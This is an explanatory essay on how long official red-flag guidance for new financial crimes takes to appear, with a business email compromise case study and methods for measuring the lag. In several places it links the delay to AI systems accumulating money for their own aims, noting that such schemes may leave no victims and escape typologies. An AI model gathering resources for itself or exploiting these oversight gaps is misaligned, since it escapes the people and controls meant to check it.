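# The delay between new financial crimes and official red-flag guidance, and what it implies for AI-controlled accumulation

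## What is a red-flag typology, and who writes them?

A red-flag typology is an official description of how one type of financial crime works, with a list of signs that might help a bank notice it. Government agencies and international bodies compile these documents from cases that banks have reported or police have investigated, and banks use them to train staff and set up monitoring software. The term "typology" strictly refers only to the description of the scheme, while a red flag is an observable sign in a customer's behaviour or transactions that suggests the crime without proving it.

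Red-flag typologies are part of the anti-money-laundering system, in which governments require banks, casinos, money transmitters and other businesses to watch for criminal money and report it. The main American statute is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers it and writes red-flag lists for American institutions. Two international bodies, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Egmont Group, also work on typologies.

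A new scheme usually runs for some time before any such list exists, and until then each bank has to recognise it unaided. The length of that delay also matters for AI-controlled accumulation, in which an AI system gathers money or assets for its own aims and not on a person's instructions. FinCEN keeps an index of the codes it asks institutions to put in their reports. The July 2026 version has an entry for fraud with deepfake media (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real) but none for AI systems that gather money for themselves.

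### From one payment to a published warning

Suppose that in 2022 a customer of an American bank cashes in a certificate of deposit, a fixed-term savings product, before it matures. She wires the $40,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange because a man she met online told her about an investment. The investment is fake, and the bank doesn't know about the man.

The bank's first chance to notice is transaction monitoring, the software rules and models that pick out transactions for human review. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes how it works. (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the federal bank supervisors set common standards.) The simplest systems list transactions above or near some threshold, such as cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, because banks must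 report cash transactions over $10,000 and some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount. Larger banks use rules that combine several conditions, or adaptive models that compare a customer's activity with her own history and with that of similar customers. Such a system might well pick out the $40,000 wire, but it could establish only that the transfer is unusual for her.

An analyst then has to decide whether the transfer is also suspicious. She looks at the account history and what the bank knows about the customer, perhaps searches the news, and writes a conclusion and a recommendation. A bank cannot complete this step with software alone. From April 2008 to September 2009, Scott Rothstein ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones, through his law firm's accounts at TD Bank. When FinCEN penalised the bank, it found that the monitoring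 software had raised alerts on those accounts, but employees had failed to recognise the activity as suspicious and had not reported it in time.

If the analyst recommends a report, a manager or committee makes the final decision, which FFIEC calls an inherently subjective judgment, and the bank records its reasons either way. The report is a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential filing to FinCEN. Banks must file one for transactions of $5,000 or more when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect a crime, or when a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. They do not have to determine which crime took place, and they may not tell the customer about the report.

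The filing deadline is 30 calendar days, or 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect. The clock starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the software raises its alert, and FFIEC asks only that the review take a "reasonable period of time". The review, in which somebody has to understand the transaction, therefore has no fixed limit. An analyst who has no description of the scheme to compare the transaction with will presumably need longest at this stage, and may not reach a conclusion at all.

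FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to its review of that year, or roughly 13,000 a day. Filers tick boxes for the kind of activity, but the boxes sort the reports only coarsely. The largest category that year was "Other Suspicious Activity", at 3.2 million, ahead of money laundering at 2 million and fraud at 1.8 million (one report can carry several types). Police and other agencies search the reports directly, so a detective who already has the name of the man behind the fake investment might find the customer's SAR that way.

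The international standards, which the Egmont Group (2025) reproduces in its charter, distinguish operational analysis from strategic analysis. Operational analysis follows particular people and money. Strategic analysis looks across many reports for trends and patterns, and it produces typologies. To find a new kind of fraud, someone has to see that many wires, from different banks and under different names, are part of one scheme.

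On 8 September 2023 FinCEN (2023) issued an alert to banks on the "pig-butchering" scam, in which fraudsters gain victims' trust over a long period and lead them into fake investments. FinCEN based the alert on open sources, information from law enforcement and its own analysis of BSA reports. The alert described the scheme's stages and listed fifteen red flags. FinCEN also asked banks filing a SAR on this kind of fraud to write "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING" in a particular field of the form and in the narrative.

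Such a code is called a key term. FinCEN and the police can use it to find every report on one scheme without guessing the words that thousands of analysts might have used. The index of key terms goes back to 2009 and is not very uniform. Some entries are a single word such as "FENTANYL", others are document numbers, and some advisories have no term at all. FinCEN has also withdrawn a few terms, including the 2024 one for settler violence in the West Bank.

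With these codes, FinCEN can use the reports that a warning brings in for a later publication. It issued an advisory on the financial exploitation of elderly people in June 2022 and an alert on cheque fraud linked to mail theft in February 2023. It published a statistical study on the first in April 2024 and on the second in September 2024, 22 and 19 months after the warnings. Each study covers a period that begins in the month of the original warning, according to the titles listed in a FinCEN notice on romance scams.

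### FATF, FinCEN and the Egmont Group

FinCEN is the US financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national agency that receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Targeting Illicit Finance* (2019), the Treasury set it up in 1990 to collect and analyse financial reports and pass them to law enforcement, and in 1994 FinCEN also began administering the BSA. It therefore reads banks' reports, writes the reporting rules, and fines banks that fail to report. Other countries organise these functions differently, as international standards allow.

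FATF, an intergovernmental body, sets those standards. Its members, including the United States, meet in plenary three times a year, and it publicly names countries whose controls against money laundering are seriously deficient. Under its Recommendation 29, every country should have an FIU. FATF also publishes reports on particular methods of moving criminal money, which are where an international red-flag list is most likely to appear. A 2026 report covers decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run as software on a blockchain without a bank as intermediary. FATF called for stronger accountability in that report, according to a summary in AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia*.

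The Egmont Group is a network of 182 FIUs based in Ottawa and named after the Egmont Palace in Brussels, where its first members met on 9 June 1995 (Boffa 2026, trade press). It offers a secure channel, the Egmont Secure Web, through which one country's FIU can ask another about a person or an account, but it does not conduct financial investigations. FinCEN received 1,131 such requests from abroad in fiscal year 2025 and sent 539. The channel depends on members keeping each other's information confidential, and the heads of the member FIUs have suspended Colombia's access over an unauthorised disclosure of information from another member.

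The charter also expects members to share typologies and asks the Egmont Group's regional groups to develop them together. But only other FIUs read what an FIU sends over the Secure Web. Banks don't learn of a pattern shared there until an FIU, FATF or the Egmont Group publishes it for them to read, so officials in several countries can know about it well before it appears on any public list.

### FinCEN's four kinds of document

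FinCEN publishes warnings under three names and statistics under a fourth. The definitions below come from the glossary to its 2025 review. Most of the examples come from FinCEN's lists of its publications and key terms. The ransomware study comes from NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*, a digest for state credit union supervisors.

| Document | Purpose | Since | Example |
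|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Comprehensive overview of a threat, often one with a national-security side | 1996 | Ransomware payments (November 2021) |
| Alert | Targeted description of a time-sensitive scheme | 2020 | Deepfake media (November 2024) |
| Notice | Narrower summary of one scheme, either emerging or already widespread | 2020 | Cryptocurrency kiosks (August 2025) |
| Financial Trend Analysis | Patterns and totals from reports that institutions have already filed | Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 | Ransomware, 2022 to 2024, with over $2.1 billion in payments (December 2025) |

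The two newer forms of warning, notices and alerts, began as responses to particular events. FinCEN issued its first notice in March 2020 about the COVID-19 pandemic, and its first alert that July about a cryptocurrency scam that involved Twitter. Since then, the labels have not been very reliable guides to content. A notice is meant for schemes that are "particularly prevalent", yet FinCEN issued an alert on pig butchering with the word "prevalent" in its title. One scheme can also appear in several documents. For example, FinCEN's notice on romance scams refers banks to the pig-butchering alert, the earlier advisory on elderly victims and two trend analyses.

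FinCEN sends some advisories, which may contain sensitive police information, only to selected institutions over a secure system. A few banks may therefore know about a scheme before any public warning about it appears.

### What a list contains

An advisory usually describes the background to the crime, one or more typologies and some case studies from police files, then lists the red flags. The pig-butchering alert sorts its flags into three groups, and the flags can differ widely.

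- Behavioural: a customer mentions an investment in virtual currency, with large returns, that a new contact told her about after approaching her unasked online or by text message.
- Financial: a customer uncharacteristically cashes in savings before they mature and then tries to wire the money to a cryptocurrency business.
- Financial: a customer receives a deposit of virtual currency equal to or slightly above what she had earlier sent out, and then sends out much larger sums. (Scammers often let a victim withdraw a little to win her confidence.)
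- Technical: the logs show repeated access to an account from devices, internet addresses or places that do not fit the customer's past pattern.

Six of the fifteen flags depend on what a customer says or how she seems to staff. Monitoring software that reads transactions and logins cannot detect these, so they help only where customers still talk to staff. A bank could in principle turn the other nine into monitoring rules, though that would take further work.

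FinCEN warns that "no single red flag is determinative" and asks institutions to consider the customer's history, ordinary business practice and whether several flags appear together. An example with invented figures shows why. If one customer in 10,000 is a victim of the scam, and a certain flag appears for 80% of victims and 1% of everybody else, then among 10,000 customers an average of 0.8 victims and about 100 innocent customers will show it. Fewer than one flagged customer in a hundred is therefore a victim. If a second, independent flag has the same rates, an average of 0.64 victims and about one other customer will show both, and the share of victims rises to about 39%. The true gain would be smaller because real flags are seldom independent. For example, a person who is merely enthusiastic about cryptocurrency may show several at once. FFIEC also notes that an inheritance, a gift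 or the sale of a house can make an honest account look very odd.

### Why banks follow lists that do not bind them

No law obliges a bank to adopt a red-flag list. The Congressional Research Service wrote that advisories "do not add new regulatory obligations", and FinCEN says institutions "may use this information" to improve their monitoring. In August 2020, when FinCEN first published its approach to enforcement, it said it would not treat a failure to meet a standard found only in guidance as a violation of law. However, Orrick's *FinCEN Outlines Approach to Bank Secrecy Act Enforcement* (2020) noted that FinCEN had kept considerable flexibility, and Sidley (2020) advised institutions to remain vigilant in reviewing FinCEN's guidance.

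That advice makes sense because the duty behind the lists is binding. A bank must file a SAR when it has "reason to suspect" a crime, and once FinCEN has publicly described a scheme, a bank that handles a textbook case of it will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to suspect anything. Even though the list is not a rule, it is evidence of what the bank could have known. The penalties can also be large. In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, having found that trillions of dollars in transactions a year went unmonitored and that the bank had wilfully failed to file SARs on about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions. Those findings concern the statutory duties rather than any particular list, but they make compliance officers reluctant to test how much of the guidance they can ignore.

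Bank examiners add to the pressure on banks to use official advisories. FFIEC lists these advisories among the ways banks identify suspicious activity, and it tells examiners to judge a bank's process for deciding on SARs more than the individual decisions. A bank that followed its process should not be criticized for choosing not to file a report, unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This protects banks that can document what they did, so they have an obvious reason to keep records showing that staff read FinCEN's advisories and acted on them.

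In at least one well-documented case, a FinCEN suggestion became an obligation in practice. FinCEN had suggested that banks with an ongoing suspicious customer file a new SAR at least every 90 days. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the purpose was to reduce the burden of repeated filings. Over time, examiners came to expect banks to also carry out a separate review of the customer after each SAR to see whether the activity had continued. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledged that people had come to read the suggestion as "a requirement or expectation" and stated that banks need not conduct any such review.

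## How can the delay be measured?

No academic study or audit seems to have measured how long red-flag lists take to appear. The closest academic work deals with what the lists contain. *Motivating a standardised approach to financial intelligence* (2024) coded 105 typology reports and 2,565 red flags by content and concluded that agencies should write typologies in a more standard way.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has timed other parts of FinCEN's work. Its *Money Laundering* (1998) reported that FinCEN missed all three deadlines that a 1994 statute set for new rules, and that a referral for a civil penalty took about three years on average, up from about 21 months in 1992. However, advisories don't require the formal procedure that new rules do, so these figures are a poor guide to the speed of warnings. Later audits address the subject only indirectly. GAO's *Bank Secrecy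 Act* (2019) concerns feedback to banks on the usefulness of their reports, and representatives of financial institutions told GAO (2024) that more updates on priority threats would help them identify suspicious activity.

Public health offers a better model, because officials there routinely time a similar sequence. Many use a target called 7-1-7, which dates from July 2021. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia, the target allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible authority, and seven more days to put the first countermeasures in place.

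To apply the target, officials need a rule for when an outbreak began. For a disease new to an area, the five countries in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* started the clock when the first linked patient developed symptoms. For a disease that is always present, they started it when the number of cases rose above the usual level by an amount that officials had chosen beforehand. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* defines each milestone as the earliest of several listed events. For example, the date of public communication is the earliest of a World Health Organization report, an announcement by a local official or doctor, a declaration of an epidemic and a few other events. Two people who follow such a rule should arrive at the same date.

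### Seven dates and three lags

The same method works for financial crime, though the delays last years. The table gives seven dates for any scheme, with a rule for each, and illustrates them with a scam whose dates are invented. In this scam, criminals copy photographs of real flats, advertise the flats at a low rent and collect deposits through payment apps from tenants who never receive keys.

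| Date | What counts (the earliest example) | Invented scam |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Cases that court papers, official reports or news stories place within the scheme | March 2014 |
| First public warning | A public statement about the scheme by anyone, official or not | March 2016 |
| First official loss figure | A government agency's total for the scheme | June 2017 |
| First prosecution | Criminal charges for running the scheme | September 2017 |
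| First national red-flag list | A public document from a national agency that names the scheme and lists signs of it | March 2018 |
| First working rule | A monitoring rule for the scheme, in use at an institution | December 2018 |
| First international list | A public red-flag list for the scheme from FATF or the Egmont Group | September 2019 |

The first public warning counts regardless of who gives it. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, which covers 398 outbreaks, credits whichever person, organisation or website first mentioned the disease in public. For a fraud, the first warning could come from a newspaper or a security firm.

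The rule for dating a red-flag list has to be stricter, because officials often worry about a technology before they know what its criminal use looks like. When FATF looked at online banking in its 1999–2000 typologies exercise, most of the experts expressed serious concern about money laundering over the internet, but FATF (2001) recorded a year later that they had no concrete indicators of it. A bank couldn't have done much with their concern. A first list therefore dates from the first document that contains observable signs, which may come well after the first official mention.

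The table doesn't cover some lists, such as those in FinCEN's non-public advisories. A regional compilation of members' cases, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering's *APG Yearly Typologies Report* (2025), is neither national nor worldwide, although a scheme may well appear there before FATF writes about it. Dates for FATF's own reports are easy to find, but the Eurasian Group's index of them, *FATF typology reports*, gives only the month and year. That is precise enough when the delay is several years, but less adequate in a crisis, when the delay may be a few weeks.

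These dates give three intervals. The publication lag is the time from onset to the first official red-flag list, which is four years for the invented scam. The international lag is the time from the first national list to one from FATF or the Egmont Group, which is 18 months in this example. The implementation lag is the time from publication of a list to a working monitoring rule in an institution. It is nine months in this example, but each institution has its own lag.

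The total delay depends on where the bank is. An American bank that worked from the national list had its rule in use four years and nine months after the scam began. If a bank in a country whose own agency published nothing had waited for FATF's list and then needed the same nine months, its rule would have come into use in June 2020, six years and three months after the scam began.

Some of the dates will be missing. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that Thai health officials recorded 1,435 events under 7-1-7 between January 2024 and June 2025, but only 827 had usable dates for the whole sequence. For financial crime, the worst gap is the date of the first working rule. Banks don't publish their monitoring rules, with good reason, because criminals would read them too.

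### The starting date decides the answer

Suppose that in 2019 a detective rereads old files and finds a tenant who lost a deposit in this way in March 2010. If that case marks the onset, the publication lag is eight years instead of four. Measured from the first public warning, the lag is two years, and measured from the first prosecution, it is six months. The longest of these lags is sixteen times the shortest, even though the list's publication date is the same in each case.

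The best starting point depends on what the delay is meant to measure. The time from onset shows how long banks had to manage without official guidance, and it is the figure to use for estimating how long a future scheme might run. It is a less fair measure of how quickly officials worked, since nobody could have written a list of red flags from a single lost deposit in 2010. The first public warning is a better starting point for judging officials' speed, because by then the information was available to any official who looked for it.

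The 2010 case could be treated with the rule for endemic diseases. People have lost deposits to false landlords for a long time, and the new elements in 2014 were presumably the scale and the use of payment apps. An investigator could date the onset to the first year in which recorded losses pass some threshold, say $10 million, which would be 2016. The threshold is arbitrary, but it prevents a single old file from adding four years to the measured delay. When a real scheme has two defensible onsets, reporting both lags seems better than picking one.

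### The share of losses before publication

A lag in years doesn't account for how much money the scheme moved in that time. A second measure, the share of recorded losses that occurred before the first national list, does. Suppose a government agency records these losses for the rental scam.

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses ($ million) | 1 | 4 | 15 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

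The list came out at the end of March 2018. If losses were spread evenly over that year, $20 million of the year's $80 million came before publication. Total losses before publication are then 1 + 4 + 15 + 40 + 20 = $80 million, or 40% of the $200 million total.

This share hardly depends on when the scam began. Without 2014 and 2015 it would be $75 million out of $195 million, or 38%, because a growing fraud causes small losses in its first years. The share does depend on when the count stops. If the scam cost another $50 million in each of 2020 and 2021, the share lost before publication would fall to 27%, even though the list came out on the same date. A share therefore means little without its closing year, and the dollar amount lost before publication is worth giving with it.

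Measuring the delay from reported losses does not work for some schemes. A mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from, has customers rather than victims, so there are no complaints to add up. An AI system that gathered money by trading or selling its work might also leave no losses to record.

Where there are victims, most of them never complain. In *Consumer Protection*, Seto Bagdoyan of GAO (2026) told Congress that the Department of Justice estimated in 2015 that 15% of fraud victims go to law enforcement. He also cited a study which found that about 5% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that takes complaints about companies. Official totals are therefore far too low, but if the proportion of victims who complain stayed constant, the error would cancel out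 of the share.

The error is unlikely to be constant, because publicity probably brings in victims who would otherwise have kept quiet. If victims were twice as likely to come forward after March 2018 as before, the true ratio of losses before publication to losses after it was twice the recorded ratio. The share then becomes 160 out of 280, or 57%. Official loss figures therefore probably understate the cost of a late list.

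Official loss figures may also miss a scheme's first years. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has no specific field for victims to name the type of fraud. Bagdoyan explained that analysts work it out from what the victim wrote. Until analysts have a name for a new scheme, they presumably record its losses under an older category, so the first official figure can appear some years after the scheme began and make it look newer than it is.

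### Hindsight and missing schemes

Economists who study cartels (groups of firms that secretly fix prices) have faced similar difficulties, because most of what they know comes from cartels that the authorities caught. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) separated two sources of error.

One is the recorded starting date, which is usually either the earliest date for which there is evidence or a date negotiated between the defendants and the authority. It is therefore unlikely to precede the true start, and it makes cartels look shorter-lived than they were. Prosecutors who charge a fraud may likewise include only the cases they can prove. But hindsight can also make the onset look too early, as with the 2010 file. Once a scheme has a name, investigators know what to look for, and they can find old cases that no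 one at the time could have recognised as the start of a new kind of crime.

The other source of error is selection. In the simplest version of Harrington and Wei's model, an active cartel has a probability λ of collapsing each year and a probability ρ of being discovered if it does not collapse. The average cartel then lasts 1/(λ + ρ − λρ) years, or about 5.3 years if both probabilities are 10%. The cartels that the authorities discover also last 5.3 years on average. As long as every cartel faces the same odds, the authorities discover the same fraction of cartels of each age, so the discovered cartels are a fair sample.

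The bias appears when cartels differ in how likely they are to collapse or be discovered. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, which makes discovered cartels look longer-lived than cartels in general. Easily found cartels have the opposite effect, because they are over-represented among discovered cartels and have shorter lives. Harrington and Wei tried 81 combinations of averages and spreads for the two probabilities. The error was below 20% in most of them, but in the worst case discovered cartels appeared to last about 34% longer than cartels in general.

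They suggest that the analysis could extend to other conspiracies, such as drug gangs and counterfeiting rings. It also applies fairly well to red-flag lists if a list's publication is treated as the scheme's discovery. A fraud that dies out within months never gets a list, so the record leans towards schemes that lasted. It also leans towards schemes that officials found easy to describe, which probably got their lists sooner. This second bias matters more for AI-controlled accumulation, because a scheme without complaining victims or an obvious offender is likely to be hard to describe.

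The cartel model's reassuring numbers may not apply to financial crimes, though, because the model assumes that cartels have always formed at a steady rate, whereas many of the schemes on FinCEN's lists are only a few years old. Suppose two frauds began in January 2023, and one got its list after a year while the other will get one after five. An average publication lag calculated in October 2026 would include only the first fraud and come out at one year, when the true average is three. Average lags for recent schemes therefore look too short, and an apparent improvement over time could come entirely from slow cases that are not yet in the record.

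The number of schemes is also small. Researchers can calculate a median delay and a margin of error from 398 outbreaks, but among half a dozen financial crimes, one unusual scheme can move the average by a year or more. It therefore makes more sense to look at the range and at what happened in each case.

Finally, banks may already have had some guidance. Suppose that in 2012 the national agency had published a general list of red flags for payment fraud, including an account that receives many similar payments from strangers and empties within hours. That describes the false landlord's account rather well. If the general list counts as guidance, banks were warned two years before the scam began, and the publication lag is negative. The table counts only a list that names the scheme, so the lag there is still four years.

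The strict count is easier to apply consistently, but it probably overstates how helpless banks were. The generous count has a worse problem, because a flag broad enough to cover frauds that do not yet exist will also fit many honest customers. For example, a real landlord who lets rooms to students receives similar payments from strangers every September and may well use them to pay the mortgage the same day.

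## How long did business email compromise go without a red-flag list?

In business email compromise, a criminal sends a payment instruction that seems to come from a trusted person, and a company or its bank wires money to the criminal's account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began counting cases in October 2013. FinCEN published its first red flags for the fraud in September 2016, almost three years later, and the Egmont Group's list followed in July 2019. The delay is much longer if measured from 2009, the date of the oldest complaints IC3 drew on.

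### A genuine payment to the wrong account

In 2013 three companies in and around Seattle lost about $1.65 million to this fraud, according to CIO, a trade magazine for technology managers. Each company believed it was paying an established supplier in China. Fraudsters had intercepted emails between the buyers and the suppliers, and then wrote to each side posing as the other. They cited an audit and told the buyers to pay into a new bank account, which belonged to the fraudsters.

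FinCEN's *Advisory to Financial Institutions on E-Mail Compromise Fraud Schemes* (2016) divides these frauds into three stages. First, the criminal gets into an email account, by trickery or hacking, and reads it to learn who pays whom and through which bank. Next, he sends a payment instruction from the hijacked account or an address that differs by a character or so, such as john_doe@abc.com instead of john-doe@abc.com. He may write to the company's bank, an employee who thinks the message is from the chief executive, or a customer who thinks a supplier has changed its account details. Finally, the bank or the employee makes the transfer.

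The money then moves on quickly, often through money mules, who receive stolen funds in their own accounts and pass them on. IC3's January 2015 alert, *Business E-mail Compromise*, explained that many mules were victims of romance or lottery scams and did not know what they were moving.

The customer's bank sees very little of this. FinCEN had already issued an advisory in December 2011 on account takeover, in which criminals get into the bank account and make the transfers themselves, so the bank has some chance of noticing a strange device or login. In business email compromise, the criminal may never touch the account. An employee authorized to send wires sends one in the usual way, and the company intends to pay. IC3 found that the sums requested were close to the victim's normal payments and that the false emails coincided with the travel dates of the executives they imitated, when an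 employee would have found it harder to check. Often the only oddity in the payment record is a new account number next to a familiar supplier's name, and suppliers also change banks for legitimate reasons.

### From the first complaints to the first list

The FBI knew about the fraud before it started counting cases. A *Scam Alert* from the FBI's Dallas office refers to an advisory issued to the private sector on 5 July 2013 about Nigerian criminals and "man-in-the-email" fraud. That advisory may not have been public, so the safer date for the first public warning is December 2013, when the FBI's Seattle division described the three local cases. In June 2014, IC3's *Scam Alerts* (2014) reported more than a year of complaints, with an average loss of about $55,000 per victim, and gave the fraud's new name, business email compromise.

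IC3 published its first total in January 2015 and raised it repeatedly. The table gives each total and its publication date.

| Published | Document | Losses since October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | IC3 alert | $215 million |
| August 2015 | IC3 alert | Over $1.2 billion |
| June 2016 | IC3 alert | $3.1 billion |
| September 2016 | FinCEN's first red-flag list | |
| May 2017 | IC3 alert, with figures to December 2016 | $5.3 billion |
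| July 2018 | IC3 alert, with figures to May 2018 | Over $12 billion |
| July 2019 | FinCEN's update and the Egmont Group's bulletin | |

FinCEN issued its advisory on 6 September 2016, two years and eleven months after the start of IC3's count, two years and nine months after the Seattle warning, and one year and seven months after the first official loss figure.

The 2009 starting point gives a lag of about seven years. IC3 wrote that it based its description of the fraud on complaints and other data "received since 2009", which suggests that analysts searched old files once they had a name for the scheme. The description was also broad enough to include older frauds, with one version covering false invoices sent by telephone or fax. The seven-year lag therefore applies to the whole group of frauds, and October 2013 seems the better starting point for the email version.

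One could also argue that the first list came earlier than September 2016. IC3's January 2015 alert names the fraud and lists features of the complaints, including the words "urgent wire transfer" in some of the emails. If it counts, the lag from October 2013 falls to just under 16 months. But IC3 was writing for companies that might become victims, and most of the features it lists are in emails that a bank may never receive. One feature, the normal size of the payments, is a reason a bank would miss the fraud. FinCEN's advisory was the first of these documents written for the people who monitor accounts.

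FinCEN developed its red flags with the FBI and the Secret Service, and quoted IC3 loss figures from twelve weeks earlier. It published the red flags before at least one major case had reached court. In March 2017, the Justice Department announced charges against a Lithuanian man accused of tricking two American internet companies into wiring more than $100 million, according to Fortune (2017).

### What criminals took before the list

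IC3's totals are for "exposed" losses, which its August alert, *Business Email Compromise* (2015), defines as actual and attempted losses combined. Fortune reported that the FBI did not track how much victims actually lost, and that about one in four American victims wired money. The amount stolen was therefore probably well below the totals in the table.

The totals also exaggerate the fraud's growth. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise* of June 2016 reported a 1,300% increase since January 2015, but the later total included reports from foreign police and financial institutions. Complaints to IC3 alone came to $1.05 billion by May 2016, nearly five times the first total of $215 million, which is still very fast growth for 18 months.

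IC3 had recorded $3.1 billion in actual and attempted losses by about the end of May 2016. JD Supra's *Wire Transfer Fraud* reports a total of $5.3 billion by the end of December. If losses built up evenly over those seven months, about $1 billion of the increase came before 6 September, when FinCEN published its first red flags for the fraud. Criminals would by then have stolen or tried to steal roughly $4.1 billion.

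That is about a third of the $12 billion recorded by May 2018, but the share is much smaller with a later closing date. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, cited an FBI figure of $26.2 billion for June 2016 to July 2019. Adding the earlier $3.1 billion gives $29.3 billion, so the share before the list falls to 14%, if the two totals have no gap or overlap. The share falls because the fraud kept growing after banks had the red flags.

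Banks also filed more reports on the fraud, from nearly 500 SARs a month in 2016 to over 1,100 a month in 2018, by FinCEN's count. The attempted thefts in them rose from $110 million a month to $301 million. Some of that increase could reflect better reporting, since FinCEN had described the fraud and given banks the key term "BEC FRAUD". But the average attempt per report also rose, from roughly $220,000 to $270,000. If banks had merely become better at spotting a constant amount of fraud, they would presumably have added smaller cases and lowered the average, so the fraud itself was probably growing.

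### Red flags for a fraud that kept changing

FinCEN's 2016 list has eleven red flags, ten of which describe a customer who emails payment instructions to the bank. Banks can check five of the eleven using payment records alone, such as a familiar payee with a new account number, or a second payment requested immediately after the first payment to a new account. The other six depend on the email, the employee who sent it, or what that employee tells the bank. FinCEN also suggested that banks confirm suspicious instructions through another channel. A telephone call is a weaker check now than it was in 2016 because criminals can imitate voices with AI.

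The list fitted some versions of the fraud better than others. If a criminal deceives an employee into entering the payment through the bank's website, the bank has no email to examine. That version seems to have become more common. In FinCEN's samples, fraudulent invoices from suppliers or clients rose from 30% of incidents in 2017 to 39% in 2018, while impersonation of the chief executive or another senior officer fell from 33% to 12%.

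The destination of the money also changed. In 2016 FinCEN named banks in China and Hong Kong as common destinations. By 16 July 2019, when FinCEN issued its *Updated Advisory on Email Compromise Fraud Schemes Targeting Vulnerable Business Processes*, the first transfer was increasingly going to another American account, probably because of mule networks inside the country. FinCEN widened its definition of email compromise fraud to cover victims such as governments and schools, and payments such as gift cards and cryptocurrency, but told banks that the 2016 red flags remained relevant.

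A mule's bank is better placed than the victim's bank to spot the fraud, because it sees an account with a low balance suddenly receive a large wire and send the money out at once. In 2016 FinCEN had only one red flag for the receiving bank, a wire that names someone other than the account holder. The Egmont Group's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* (2019) lists all eleven of FinCEN's red flags and five new ones. Three of the new ones concern the receiving account: money that leaves immediately, an amount out of line with the customer's profile, and a sudden rise in an intermediary's balances. IC3 had already described how mules worked in January 2015, four and a half years earlier.

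FinCEN's press release gives 15 July 2019 as the Egmont bulletin's publication date, but the bulletin itself is dated 30 July. On either date, the international lag is between 34 and 35 months, almost as long as the publication lag before it. Little of this second delay can have been spent finding out how the fraud worked, because most of the bulletin's content had been public since 2016. The bulletin repeats FinCEN's three stages and its example of the altered email address. Eleven FIUs worked on it, led by those of the United States and Luxembourg, and the heads of the member FIUs endorsed it at a plenary in The Hague, according to the Egmont Group's *New Publication*.

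The Egmont indicators mattered most to banks whose own authorities had no list. Luxembourg's FIU, for example, refers banks to them in its note on forged transfer orders, as the law firm Elvinger Hoss explains in *Forged transfer orders*.

### Did recalling the money do more?

Before it published the red flags, FinCEN already had its Rapid Response Program, which dates from 2015 and tries to stop stolen money after it has gone abroad. A victim or the victim's bank complains to law enforcement, which passes the details to FinCEN. FinCEN then contacts the financial intelligence unit in the country where the money went and encourages the authorities there to hold the funds or reverse the wire. Nobody has to recognise a pattern in the payments, because the victim already knows the money has gone to the wrong place.

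In 2016 FinCEN reported more success recovering funds when victims or banks alerted law enforcement within 24 hours, and the Egmont Group warned that the recovery rate drops significantly after that.

By July 2019 the programme had recovered more than $500 million. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki (2026), told Congress in July 2026 that it had helped interdict nearly $2 billion since it began. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported from the same testimony that the money belonged to more than 5,700 American individuals and businesses. The total also covers other frauds, including phone scams and fake investments. Business email compromise accounted for $120.5 million of the $268.2 million interdicted since 20 January 2025, according to FinCEN (2026).

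Victims don't always get interdicted money back. Over that same recent period, they recovered $157.3 million, or 59% of the amount interdicted. FinCEN described the money in its earlier announcements as "recovered", so the older totals may not be comparable with the newer ones.

These sums are modest compared with the losses. FinCEN said in September 2016 that it had helped recover "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the past year. If that meant at least $200 million, not much more than $300 million of the 2019 total was recovered after the advisory. Banks reported almost $9 billion in attempted thefts over the same period, so the programme recovered around 3% of that amount. But many of those attempts failed, and if a quarter of the $9 billion left victims' accounts, the recovered share is about 13%. The share would be higher for money sent abroad, since the $9 billion includes domestic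 transfers that the programme was not designed to recover.

No comparable figure exists for the red flags. A bank that reads the advisory may call a customer and stop a wire, but official totals don't count prevented losses separately. IC3 wrote in 2015 that greater awareness had helped businesses detect the fraud before paying, and that some financial institutions were holding international wires longer to check them. It gave no numbers, and those checks predate FinCEN's list. The available evidence suggests that recall did more than the red flags, mainly because its results can be counted and it was running about a year sooner.

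The recall programme seems to reach mostly large cases, though. Nearly $2 billion across about 5,700 victims is roughly $350,000 each, while the average exposed loss in complaints to IC3 up to May 2016 was about $67,000. The programme also reached few victims in its eleven years compared with the 78,000 incidents the FBI had recorded worldwide by May 2018.

It also works best when the victim notices quickly. An employee who wires money on a false order from the chief executive may learn the truth as soon as the two speak. A company that pays a false invoice often finds out only when the real supplier asks for its money, which may be weeks after the first 24 hours. By 2018 false invoices were the most common form of the fraud. In those cases a bank that questions the new account number before it sends the wire has a much better chance of saving the money than FinCEN does afterwards.

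## How long did it take to publish red flags for ransomware payments?

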